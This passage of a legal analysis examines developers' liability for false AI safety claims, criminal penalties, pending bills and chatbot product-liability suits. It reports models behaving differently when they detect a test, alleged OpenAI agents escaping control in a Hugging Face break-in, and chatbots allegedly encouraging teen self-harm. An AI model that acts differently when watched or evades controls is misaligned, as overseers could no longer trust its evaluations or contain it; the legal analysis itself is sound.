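The leading American case on misleading opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). When Omnicare, a supplier of medicines to nursing homes, sold shares to the public, it told investors that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and investors sued under a securities law that doesn't require proof of intent.

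The Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. An opinion can still lead to liability if the speaker doesn't hold it or if it contains a false fact. For example, "We believe the risk is low because outside experts tested the model" contains a false fact if no outside expert tested it. An opinion can also mislead by leaving out facts about how the speaker formed it. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or after its lawyers said it wasn't.

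A developer would be in a similar position if it called the risk low when its own safety team had put it at 10%, or when nobody had assessed it. But the Court said a speaker need not disclose every fact that points the other way, so if one of fifty researchers disagreed, the developer could probably leave that out. Context also matters, because investors expect a formal filing to reflect careful inquiry, and readers would expect more from a safety report than from a chief executive's remark on a podcast.

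*Omnicare* interpreted a securities law, so it doesn't bind a court applying SB 53. The court would probably still reach a similar result, because an opinion with no proper basis is not "reasonable under the circumstances", even if the developer sincerely holds it.

### Silence

Saying nothing is usually lawful unless a rule requires disclosure. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), another securities case, the Supreme Court distinguished silence from a half-truth. A child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth by saying only that they had dessert, but not by staying silent.

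SB 53 requires large developers to summarise in their reports the risk assessments carried out under their frameworks, along with the results. If a developer leaves out an assessment or its results, the state can seek a penalty for that alone. The act doesn't clearly require developers to report an alarming finding from an experiment outside the framework. A developer that omitted one would then be liable only if the omission made something else in the report misleading, such as a statement that its researchers had found no sign of danger.

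### Hard cases

Some models behave better when they detect a test. In its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic disclosed that the model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in one. If a model refused 99% of dangerous requests in tests but only 90% of those from real users, the developer could accurately state that it "refused 99% of dangerous requests in testing". The statement would still be a half-truth if the developer omitted evidence it had that the model recognised the tests.

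It is harder to judge a developer that never checked whether its model behaves differently when tested. Under SB 53, liability would depend on whether a reasonable developer would have checked, and ignorance is a poor excuse because the problem is well known in the industry. Volkswagen's diesel cars had a similar problem, since their software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. But Volkswagen programmed its cars to do this, whereas a developer may never have intended its model to, so a fraud claim could fail even though the published figure is just as misleading.

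A developer can drop a promise without having made a false claim, unless it never meant to keep the promise. SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish a material change to a framework, with a justification. A developer could remove a test from its framework on 1 June, release a model on 5 June and publish the new framework on 30 June. It would have met the deadline, but for more than three weeks anyone reading its website would have believed that the test was still compulsory. If it also announced on 5 June that it had followed its framework, that statement would probably be misleading.

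Redactions raise a similar problem. SB 53 lets developers redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Suppose a developer lists eleven tests that its model passed and redacts a twelfth that it failed. It may have a good reason, since criminals could learn from the result what the model can do. But if the developer writes in its summary that "the model performed well in our tests", readers can't see the failed test that makes this claim misleading.

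The attorney general would have to know enough to ask for the full text. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would receive it immediately. For verifiers' reports, officials could also challenge a redaction as too broad and get a decision within 30 days.

### The word "safe" and the state lawsuits

Advertisers may use vague praise that no sensible buyer takes literally, which lawyers call puffery. A developer could argue that "safe" is puffery because everyone knows that chatbots make mistakes. The argument is weaker when the claim is aimed at parents, because the FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group by how that group would understand it. To a parent deciding whether a 13-year-old may use a chatbot, "safe" suggests that the company has looked for dangers to children and dealt with the serious ones.

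At least eleven states are suing OpenAI over statements about safety. Florida was the first, on 1 June 2026, and also sued Sam Altman personally. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. One of the complaint's ten counts is fraudulent misrepresentation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed the safety evaluation of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into one week to beat a Google launch.

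If Florida can prove this, it can more easily challenge the word "safe" by comparing it with what the company did to justify it. Florida's consumer law also helps the state, because a violation counts as wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, but a judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Florida then asked for a temporary order that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). The request was still pending in late October.

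Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. They allege that the company misled users about whether it had tested ChatGPT adequately, while weakening safeguards to raise revenue, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims.

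OpenAI responded to the states' lawsuit that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted policies for the whole industry, not just one company (Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards and parental controls. If these work, they could help OpenAI resist an order about future advertising. They would not excuse a false claim made before August, because a court judges a statement by the facts when it was made.

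Oregon's suit, filed on 17 November, also covers the newer product. According to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), the state alleges that teenagers can easily bypass the safeguards and that the service did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide or self-harm. A court could test those allegations by opening an account and asking the same questions.

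California sued OpenAI a day earlier over the Hugging Face break-in, using the state's general law against unfair competition. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, despite assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). "Constant oversight" is more specific than "safe", and it should be possible to check it against monitoring records. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it is challenging (Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards.

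That reply may be a fair complaint about the state's choice of target, but it doesn't answer the charge of deception. If every lab has trouble controlling its agents, a lab needs to be more careful about promising strict control. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on whether any of the disputed statements was false.

### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects some false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. But the Constitution doesn't protect fraud, and under *Central Hudson* (1980) it doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, such as false advertising.

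Developers' statements about safety are often part advertisement and part contribution to a public debate. The California Supreme Court considered a similar mixture in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), after Nike had defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories in press releases and letters. The court held that these statements could count as commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it without a decision, and Nike settled. The case arose under the unfair competition law that California is now using against OpenAI.

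Scientific conclusions get more protection. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a federal appeals court dismissed a drug maker's false advertising claim over a journal article that favoured a competitor's drug for premature babies. The court reasoned that conclusions on an unsettled scientific question are closer to opinion when they rest on real data and the article describes its methods accurately. By the same reasoning, a developer that publishes genuine test results and argues that they show a low risk should be fairly safe from liability, even if most experts disagree, but a developer that invents the results would not be.

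SB 53's ban extends beyond advertisements and required reports. Read literally, it covers a newspaper article in which a chief executive opposes a bill and calls fears of catastrophe exaggerated. Punishing that article would raise serious constitutional doubts, although the good-faith exception would protect most sincere arguments. The state would have a much stronger case against a developer that misreported its own tests.

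Florida's request for a temporary order is also harder to win because American courts are wary of banning speech before a trial has established that it is false. A judge could more easily bar OpenAI from making a specific claim about testing that the evidence already contradicts than from calling its product safe at all.

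## Criminal penalties for false safety claims

The United States has no specific crime of lying about an AI model's safety, so prosecutors would have to use general laws against fraud and false statements. President Donald Trump said in September that existing authorities already gave the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Whether those tools are adequate for false safety claims depends largely on the audience. A lie to a federal agency, a customer or an investor can be a felony, while the same lie on a public website may not be a crime.

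### False statements to the federal government

Section 1001 of the federal criminal code punishes anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison. A false statement is material if it is capable of influencing an official decision, even if it doesn't influence one. The speaker doesn't have to be under oath.

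Some developers let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, test their models under voluntary agreements. Lying to the center about an earlier test would fall under Section 1001, as would lying to a congressional committee during an investigation. The section probably wouldn't cover false statements in a blog post or in a report that a developer publishes only because California requires it. State criminal law may cover some of what Section 1001 does not. In New York, it is a felony to file a document with a public office knowing that it is false and intending to defraud the state.

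The word "willfully" protects people who make honest mistakes. Since 2014 the Justice Department has accepted that prosecutors must show the defendant knew the lie was unlawful. Such knowledge is seldom hard to prove against a senior officer with a legal department, but the requirement could protect a junior engineer who filled in a form without knowing where it would go.

A criminal conviction can also bring a much larger fine than the state AI laws allow. Under a general federal sentencing law, a court can fine a company convicted of a felony up to $500,000, twice the gain from the crime or twice the victims' loss, whichever is greatest. If the hypothetical developer's gain is $400 million, the maximum fine is $800 million. That fine alone would deter the developer only if the chance of punishment were above 50%.

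The developer would dispute the figure, and could argue that it earned the $400 million by releasing the model early and that the lie only hid the early release afterwards. A jury would have to find the amount beyond a reasonable doubt, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Southern Union v. United States* (2012) that juries must decide any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine.

### Fraud on customers and investors

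Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property through material falsehoods, carried out by phone, internet or other interstate communication. Prosecutors must prove intent to defraud, and the maximum sentence is usually 20 years.

Fraud doesn't require the victim to lose money. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a contractor won painting work on public projects in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The contractor argued that the state got the work it paid for, but the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions. By the same reasoning, a developer could defraud a hospital that bought its model because of a false claim about a safety test, even if the model worked perfectly.

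Wire fraud charges are much less useful when the victim is a regulator, because wire fraud, like mail fraud, must target the victim's property. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a state's unissued gambling licence was not the state's property, so lying to get one was not mail fraud. A developer that lied to get permission to release a model would probably have the same defence. Members of the public who read a false report and bought nothing have not lost any property either.

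Securities fraud covers lies in connection with buying or selling shares. The maximum sentence is 20 years under the main securities law and 25 years under a separate law for companies with publicly registered shares. The main law also covers private companies, so it applies even to a developer that raises money only from venture capitalists. However, the lie must matter to investors, and a missed safety test might not matter to them unless it could lead to lawsuits, a recall or the loss of customers.

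Recent share offerings have greatly increased the sums at stake. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. If another developer lied about a test during an offering of the same size, and the lie inflated the share price by 1%, buyers would overpay by about $800 million. A fine of twice their loss could reach $1.6 billion.

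### Sarbanes–Oxley certification

Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Under the act, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify that each annual and quarterly report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet these requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. For a wilful violation, the maximums are 20 years and $5 million.

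The act already binds several frontier developers or their parent companies. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been listed for years. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI early in 2026, went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's officers will probably sign their first certificates in early 2027, with the annual report for 2026. Its share offering documents did not need these certificates, but wilfully lying in such documents is a separate crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

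The certificate covers safety only indirectly. If a company told investors in its annual report that it tested every model before release, and the chief executive knew this was false, certifying the report could be a crime. The certificate doesn't apply to a safety report on the company's website.

Studies of the certificates have produced mixed results. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no clear effect on share prices when large American companies first certified their accounts in 2002, which suggests that investors learned little from the signatures. Hirtle (2006) found that the shares of bank holding companies rose when their chief executives certified. Outsiders find banks especially hard to assess, so they may learn more from a signature. If so, certification by AI developers might also be informative.

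Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that, after the act, companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but their real activities more, for example by cutting research spending to meet a profit target. A developer afraid to misreport a test might similarly choose an easier test and report the result truthfully. None of these studies isolates the effect of the threat of prison, because the act also introduced audits of internal controls and a new regulator for auditors.

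Prosecutors have rarely used the certification offence, and they lost the first trial under it. Richard Scrushy ran HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, but in 2005 a jury acquitted Scrushy of every charge, including false certification.

Certification may help more by creating evidence. Before signing the company's certificate, many chief executives now ask their subordinates to sign internal ones. At an AI developer, the head of testing would have to state in writing that each test took place. If a test hadn't taken place, prosecutors would know whom to question first, and a chief executive who had relied on the internal certificate would have a good defence.

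### SB 1047 and the penalty of perjury

Early versions of California's SB 1047 required a senior officer to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the developer was complying with the bill. Perjury carries up to four years in prison in California. The startup investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how people would misuse their models. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie.

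Wiener was largely right, since an officer who honestly believed the certificate would have had a defence. But California's perjury law treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker doesn't know to be true as equivalent to a knowing lie, so an officer who signed without checking could have been prosecuted. The bill's duties also depended on difficult judgements about how dangerous a model might become, and even a careful officer might have found it hard to certify compliance without qualification.

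The California Legislature amended the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) ten times between March and August 2024. The amendments of 19 August removed the penalty of perjury. Wiener's office said that opponents had misrepresented the clause and that a civil penalty would deter lying well enough.

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), still required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a compliance statement every year. The developer also had to submit one within 30 days of first releasing a model or putting it to use. The statement had to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, which documents they had reviewed, and how to contact any outsiders they had relied on.

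This description might have been more useful to an investigator than the perjury clause, because it would have listed documents and witnesses. But the civil penalty was weaker than Wiener's office suggested, because the percentage fine required harm or an imminent threat. If an officer falsely stated that a test had taken place and the model turned out to be harmless, the developer would probably have owed nothing.

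California's SB 53 reversed this arrangement a year later. The state can fine a large developer for a false statement even if nobody is hurt, but no officer has to sign anything under penalty of perjury. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November 2026. His federal agenda includes fines for violating safety standards, independent verification and whistleblower protection, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

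### False safety reports in the federal bills

None of the leading federal bills appears to create a separate crime of lying in a safety report. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reports that the June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have doubled the fines for mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering when the offender used AI. This provision was more obviously aimed at criminals who use AI to deceive people, and a developer that lied about its own model might have faced the higher fine only if it had used AI to commit the fraud. The bill introduced in July dropped the provision, and its ban on knowingly false transparency reports carries only civil penalties.

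A new crime may not be necessary. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would require large developers to send the Commerce Department summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. It would also require all frontier developers to report serious incidents. Because these documents would go to a federal agency, a knowing and wilful lie in them would be a crime under Section 1001.

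The same would probably apply to a report the act required a developer to publish on its website. In *United States v. Yermian* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a defendant can be guilty under Section 1001 without knowing that the matter was within a federal agency's jurisdiction. Prosecutors would still have to show that the report mattered to the agency's work.

Section 1001 would also cover the outside organisations that verify a developer's safety measures. The bill would shield them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, but not from prosecution. The lead assessor would have to certify that each report was accurate and left out nothing material, so one who knowingly made a false certification could go to prison.

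Senate negotiators were discussing a broader approach in September. Reuters reported that the commerce secretary might gain the power to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A false answer would fall under Section 1001, so this power would extend criminal liability to many safety claims that are hard to prosecute now.

### Charges in the hypothetical case

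The hypothetical developer reports that it ran a test it had skipped. If an engineer mistakenly marked the test as complete and everyone else relied on that record, nobody has committed any of the crimes described above. The company might still owe a civil penalty under SB 53 for carelessness.

Prosecutors could charge a head of testing who knowingly gave an unsuspecting chief executive a false report to sign, because federal law also punishes a person who causes someone innocent to carry out the criminal act. They could charge the company too, since a company is generally liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit.

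Prosecuting the chief executive would require evidence of what he knew, such as a message telling him about the missing test or testimony from the head of testing. He would also count as knowing a fact if he believed it was very likely true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, but merely failing to ask would not be enough. This standard comes from *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, and criminal courts also use it. Under food and drug law, a manager can be convicted over a violation he knew nothing about, but no such rule applies to AI models.

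The charge would depend on where the false statement went.

| Where the lie appeared | Most likely crime | What prosecutors must prove besides a knowing lie | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on the developer's website | Possibly none | – | – |
| In answers to a federal agency | False statement (Section 1001) | That it could influence the agency, and that the speaker knew lying was unlawful | 5 years |
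| In documents sent to a customer | Wire fraud | A scheme to obtain the customer's money, and that the test mattered to the sale | 20 years |
| In a presentation to investors | Securities fraud | A link to buying or selling shares, and that the test mattered to investors | 20 years, or 25 if the company is listed |
| In a listed company's annual report | False certification | That the officer knew the report did not meet the legal requirements | 10 years, or 20 if wilful |

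If the developer only put the report on its website, prosecutors could still try a wire fraud charge, since the early release brought in $400 million from customers. They would have to show that the developer meant the false claim to help it win that money, which is harder because most customers never read safety reports. The case would be much stronger if even one customer had asked for proof of the test before signing a contract, and an email with the report attached could lead to a charge carrying up to 20 years in prison.

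### Crimes of dangerous conduct

Several congressional bills would make dangerous conduct itself a crime, even if the developer never lied. The bills differ widely in what they require the defendant to have known.

The FRONTIER Act's criminal clause applies to anyone who wilfully breaks an emergency order suspending or restricting a model, or directs someone else to break one. The maximum penalty is 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation. An order would cover fine-tuned copies of the model and bind anyone who knew of the order and helped the developer break it. A developer that thought a final order was mistaken would have to challenge it in a federal court in Washington. It apparently could not wait until it was prosecuted to argue that the order was invalid.

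This crime is fairly narrow because it would apply only to a defendant who had received a written order to stop. It would not address the skipped test unless the government found out and issued an order. A lie that prevented the government from issuing one would carry at most five years in prison under Section 1001, half the maximum for disobeying the order.

Senator Josh Hawley originally proposed letting prosecutors charge companies that knew their AI agents were capable of criminal conduct and failed to create reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. In October, he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which goes further. MeriTalk reports that the act would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed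 to take reasonable precautions against it. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly or face prison.

"Had reason to know" is close to negligence, which is a low standard for a serious crime. The bill would have applied awkwardly to the Hugging Face break-in. Prosecutors could easily show that OpenAI knew about the danger, because it was measuring its models' hacking ability. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable, which experts could disagree about in good faith.

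The bill would cover any company or person who knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly" causes hacking damage. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and it is unclear how a court would decide whether software was aware of one. The bill would be clearer if it required the user to have been reckless.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the harshest penalties. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department sets safety rules, and would permanently ban systems that surpass people in most fields or could disempower humanity. Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could be barred from the AI industry for 10 years, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and people working alone,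 according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets linked to a violation. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

A breach of the pause would be much easier to prove than a lie. The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and the hypothetical training run used about 45 times that. Prosecutors could rely on computing records and electricity bills. The permanent ban would be harder to enforce fairly, because researchers may not know before training a model whether the ban will cover it, and so could dispute whether they had consciously ignored a risk.

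Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, also plans a bill with criminal penalties. Crowell & Moring describe reports that it would punish AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards, and would create a crime of deploying a model that destroys civilian populations. Prosecutors could charge that crime only after the mass deaths had occurred, so the rule about safeguards would probably matter more in practice.

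A narrower bill, Senator Hawley's GUARD Act, has advanced further. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill, which would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage minors to harm themselves (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). It covers chatbots' behavior rather than developers' claims about them.

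### Theranos, Volkswagen and Boeing

Three well-known prosecutions over false product claims show who tends to go to prison. They differ in whom the companies deceived and how directly senior managers were involved in the lies.

Theranos, a startup, falsely claimed that its machines could run a wide range of tests accurately on a few drops of blood. In 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, on four charges of defrauding investors or conspiring to do so. It acquitted her of four charges concerning patients and could not agree on three others. A second jury convicted the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, of all twelve charges against him, including those concerning patients. The judge sentenced Holmes to more than 11 years in prison and Balwani to nearly 13.

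Holmes had presented the company to investors herself but had little direct contact with patients, which may explain the difference between the verdicts. The head of an AI developer may also be easier to convict for deceiving a few large investors than for deceiving millions of users, even if an unsafe model puts the users in more danger.

Volkswagen deceived regulators and customers about its diesel cars' emissions. It pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine. American judges sentenced James Liang, an engineer, to 40 months in prison and Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had dealt with regulators, to seven years. Prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. His trial in Germany opened in 2024 and soon stopped because of his health. In 2025 a German court convicted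 four other former managers and engineers and sent two of them to prison.

The Boeing case most resembles the hypothetical one because it involved a lie to a regulator about safety. Prosecutors said two of the company's technical pilots misled the Federal Aviation Administration about flight-control software that could push the 737 MAX's nose down. The regulator therefore left the software out of its report on pilot training. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to postpone a prosecution for conspiring to defraud the United States. Most of this was compensation for airlines and victims' families.

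The criminal fine was only $243.6 million, the amount prosecutors calculated Boeing had saved by avoiding extra simulator training. After prosecutors accused Boeing of breaking the agreement, a new agreement in 2025 doubled the total fine to $487.2 million, the legal maximum of twice the gain. A judge dismissed the criminal case that November.

Nobody at Boeing went to prison. Prosecutors tried only Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot, on charges of defrauding the airlines that bought the planes. His lawyers argued that engineers had not told him how the software had changed, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Knowledge of a model may be just as divided among employees at a large AI developer.

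These cases suggest that founders who make false claims in person are easier to convict than the heads of large companies. They also show that prosecutors can get large payments from a company without proving who was responsible. These payments may punish shareholders more than the people who lied.

### The risk of silence

Criminal penalties could make developers say less about safety and search less thoroughly for dangers. Suppose an officer signs a report containing 100 factual claims, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of turning out wrong in a way that looks deliberate. The chance that at least one does is about 10%, compared with 1% for a report with ten claims. A lawyer might sensibly advise the officer to sign the shorter report, even if every claim in the longer one seemed true.

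Criminal penalties could do even more harm by discouraging testing. A developer that measures a model's ability to hack creates evidence that it knew about the danger. If the law punished only developers with actual knowledge, a developer that never tested for it would have a better defence. The Hawley–Murphy bill reduces this problem by also covering developers that had reason to know, but this broadens criminal liability.

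Some evidence suggests that companies avoid strict disclosure rules when they can. Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008) found that a growing number of American companies stopped reporting to the securities regulator after Sarbanes–Oxley, while their shares continued to trade. Many were small companies facing high compliance costs, so the study is weak evidence of how companies respond to the threat of prison. Large AI developers would also find it harder to stop reporting, because they need investors' money.

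If disclosure is voluntary, punishing false disclosures gives a company another reason to stop disclosing. The most direct remedy is to require disclosure. At the Senate hearing in September, Chris Painter of METR urged companies and the government to publish more about models' capabilities, safeguards and incidents, and several senators agreed. Krishnan reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge because companies could stop following it. Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to test for serious risks and publish reports on new models, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

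A developer could still meet such a duty with vague statements. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by specifying the facts to disclose, such as the name and date of each test, the model version and the full result. An honest officer could state these with confidence, and an investigator could check them against logs.

Requiring proof of a knowing lie also protects honest developers, because an officer who underestimates a risk has not committed a crime. But prosecutors will lose some cases against guilty people, as they may have with Scrushy. Civil fines can cover careless errors, so a legislature could reserve prison for deliberate lies.

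Safe harbours, which protect people who report problems or follow certain rules, could encourage developers to admit errors. American pilots have had one for decades. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a flying rule and reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA can generally avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI incidents would protect developers that report unintentional failures, but not those that lie.

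Section 1001 has no exception for someone who later corrects a lie, so a manager who regrets a false report may think it safer to stay silent. The Justice Department's Criminal Division said in 2025 that it would decline to prosecute companies that promptly reported their own crimes, cooperated and fixed the problem, unless there were aggravating circumstances. The policy doesn't cover the individuals who lied. Congress could protect anyone who corrected a safety report before an investigation began and before the error caused harm, but some people would then lie and correct the report only if they feared discovery.

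Whistleblowers make it riskier for a company to hide information by staying silent. Retaliating against someone for truthfully telling law enforcement about a possible federal offence is already a federal crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison. An employee who reports only a breach of SB 53 doesn't get this protection, because SB 53 is a state law. If Congress required safety reports to a federal agency, an employee who told the FBI about a deliberate lie in one would be covered.

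SB 1047 would also have required each company to have an anonymous internal channel for complaints about false safety statements. According to AGORA, the developer would have had to share the complaints at least quarterly with officers and directors not implicated in them. An officer who received a complaint about a missing test and then signed a report saying the test had been done would find it hard to convince a jury that he hadn't known.

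## Product liability for AI models

Fines and prison sentences punish a developer but rarely compensate the people it has injured. Injured people usually have to sue for compensation. Many of those now suing chatbot companies rely on product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods. The rules differ from state to state, but a claimant generally has to prove that the defendant supplied a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused an injury.

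### Products, services and ideas

Strict product liability applies to products but not to services, and courts generally don't count ideas or information as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable. A chatbot's misidentification of a mushroom resembles the information in the book, although the software that produced it is more like a machine, which is a product.

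The most detailed ruling on chatbots so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app in which users talk to chatbots that play fictional people. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app and that, moments before his death, a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character had urged him to come home to it.

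The court ruled in May 2025 that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks or any way to exclude indecent content, and chatbots that imitated human mannerisms. The company also argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. The court was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

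Garcia also sued Google, which had supplied the app's computing and previously employed its founders, and the court let that part of the case continue too. According to AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, one of the main questions was whether a company can be liable as a component maker when its language model is built into someone else's system. Frontier developers could face the same argument because they sell access to their models to thousands of businesses.

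A court assumes at this early stage that the claimant's allegations are true. The parties settled in January 2026, so the claimant never had to prove that the app was defective. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early victories like this one might give claimants false hope. The court's distinction between design and expression may also be hard to apply. For example, training a model in a way that makes it flatter people is a design choice, but it harms users only through the words the model produces.

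OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If California's courts agree that it is a service rather than a product, claimants there could not sue under strict liability but could still sue for negligence. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), a judge likewise ruled that social media platforms were not products but let negligence claims go ahead. A jury later found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child, and in June 2026 the court refused to overturn the verdict, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal.

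### Design defects

American courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the reasonable-alternative-design test, the claimant must show that a different, reasonable design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that without it the product was not reasonably safe.

California lets claimants rely on either a consumer-expectation test or a test that weighs a design's risks against its benefits. Under the second test, *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) requires the manufacturer to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury. Placing the burden on the manufacturer could matter a great deal, because most of the important cases against OpenAI are in California and OpenAI knows far more about its design choices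 than any user does.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best known of these cases. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT began as his homework assistant, then guided him through methods of suicide and drew him away from people who could have helped (Los Angeles Times (2025)). The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* makes strict liability and negligence claims over the product's design and its lack of warnings. According to Courthouse News, the Raines say ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" because OpenAI had built it to validate whatever a user expressed.

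The consumer-expectation test seems to favour the Raines, since few parents would expect a homework assistant to discuss suicide methods with their child. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. OpenAI could argue that the public has no settled idea of how a chatbot should respond to someone in crisis, and that a jury needs expert testimony to weigh the risks and benefits.

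A claimant suing a carmaker might propose a stronger fuel tank as an alternative design, but a language model has no single part to replace. Retraining it to respond differently to suicidal users may also change how it responds to novelists, nurses and worried friends. Claimants can more easily propose changes to the system around the model, such as age checks, alerts to parents, or a filter that ends dangerous conversations.

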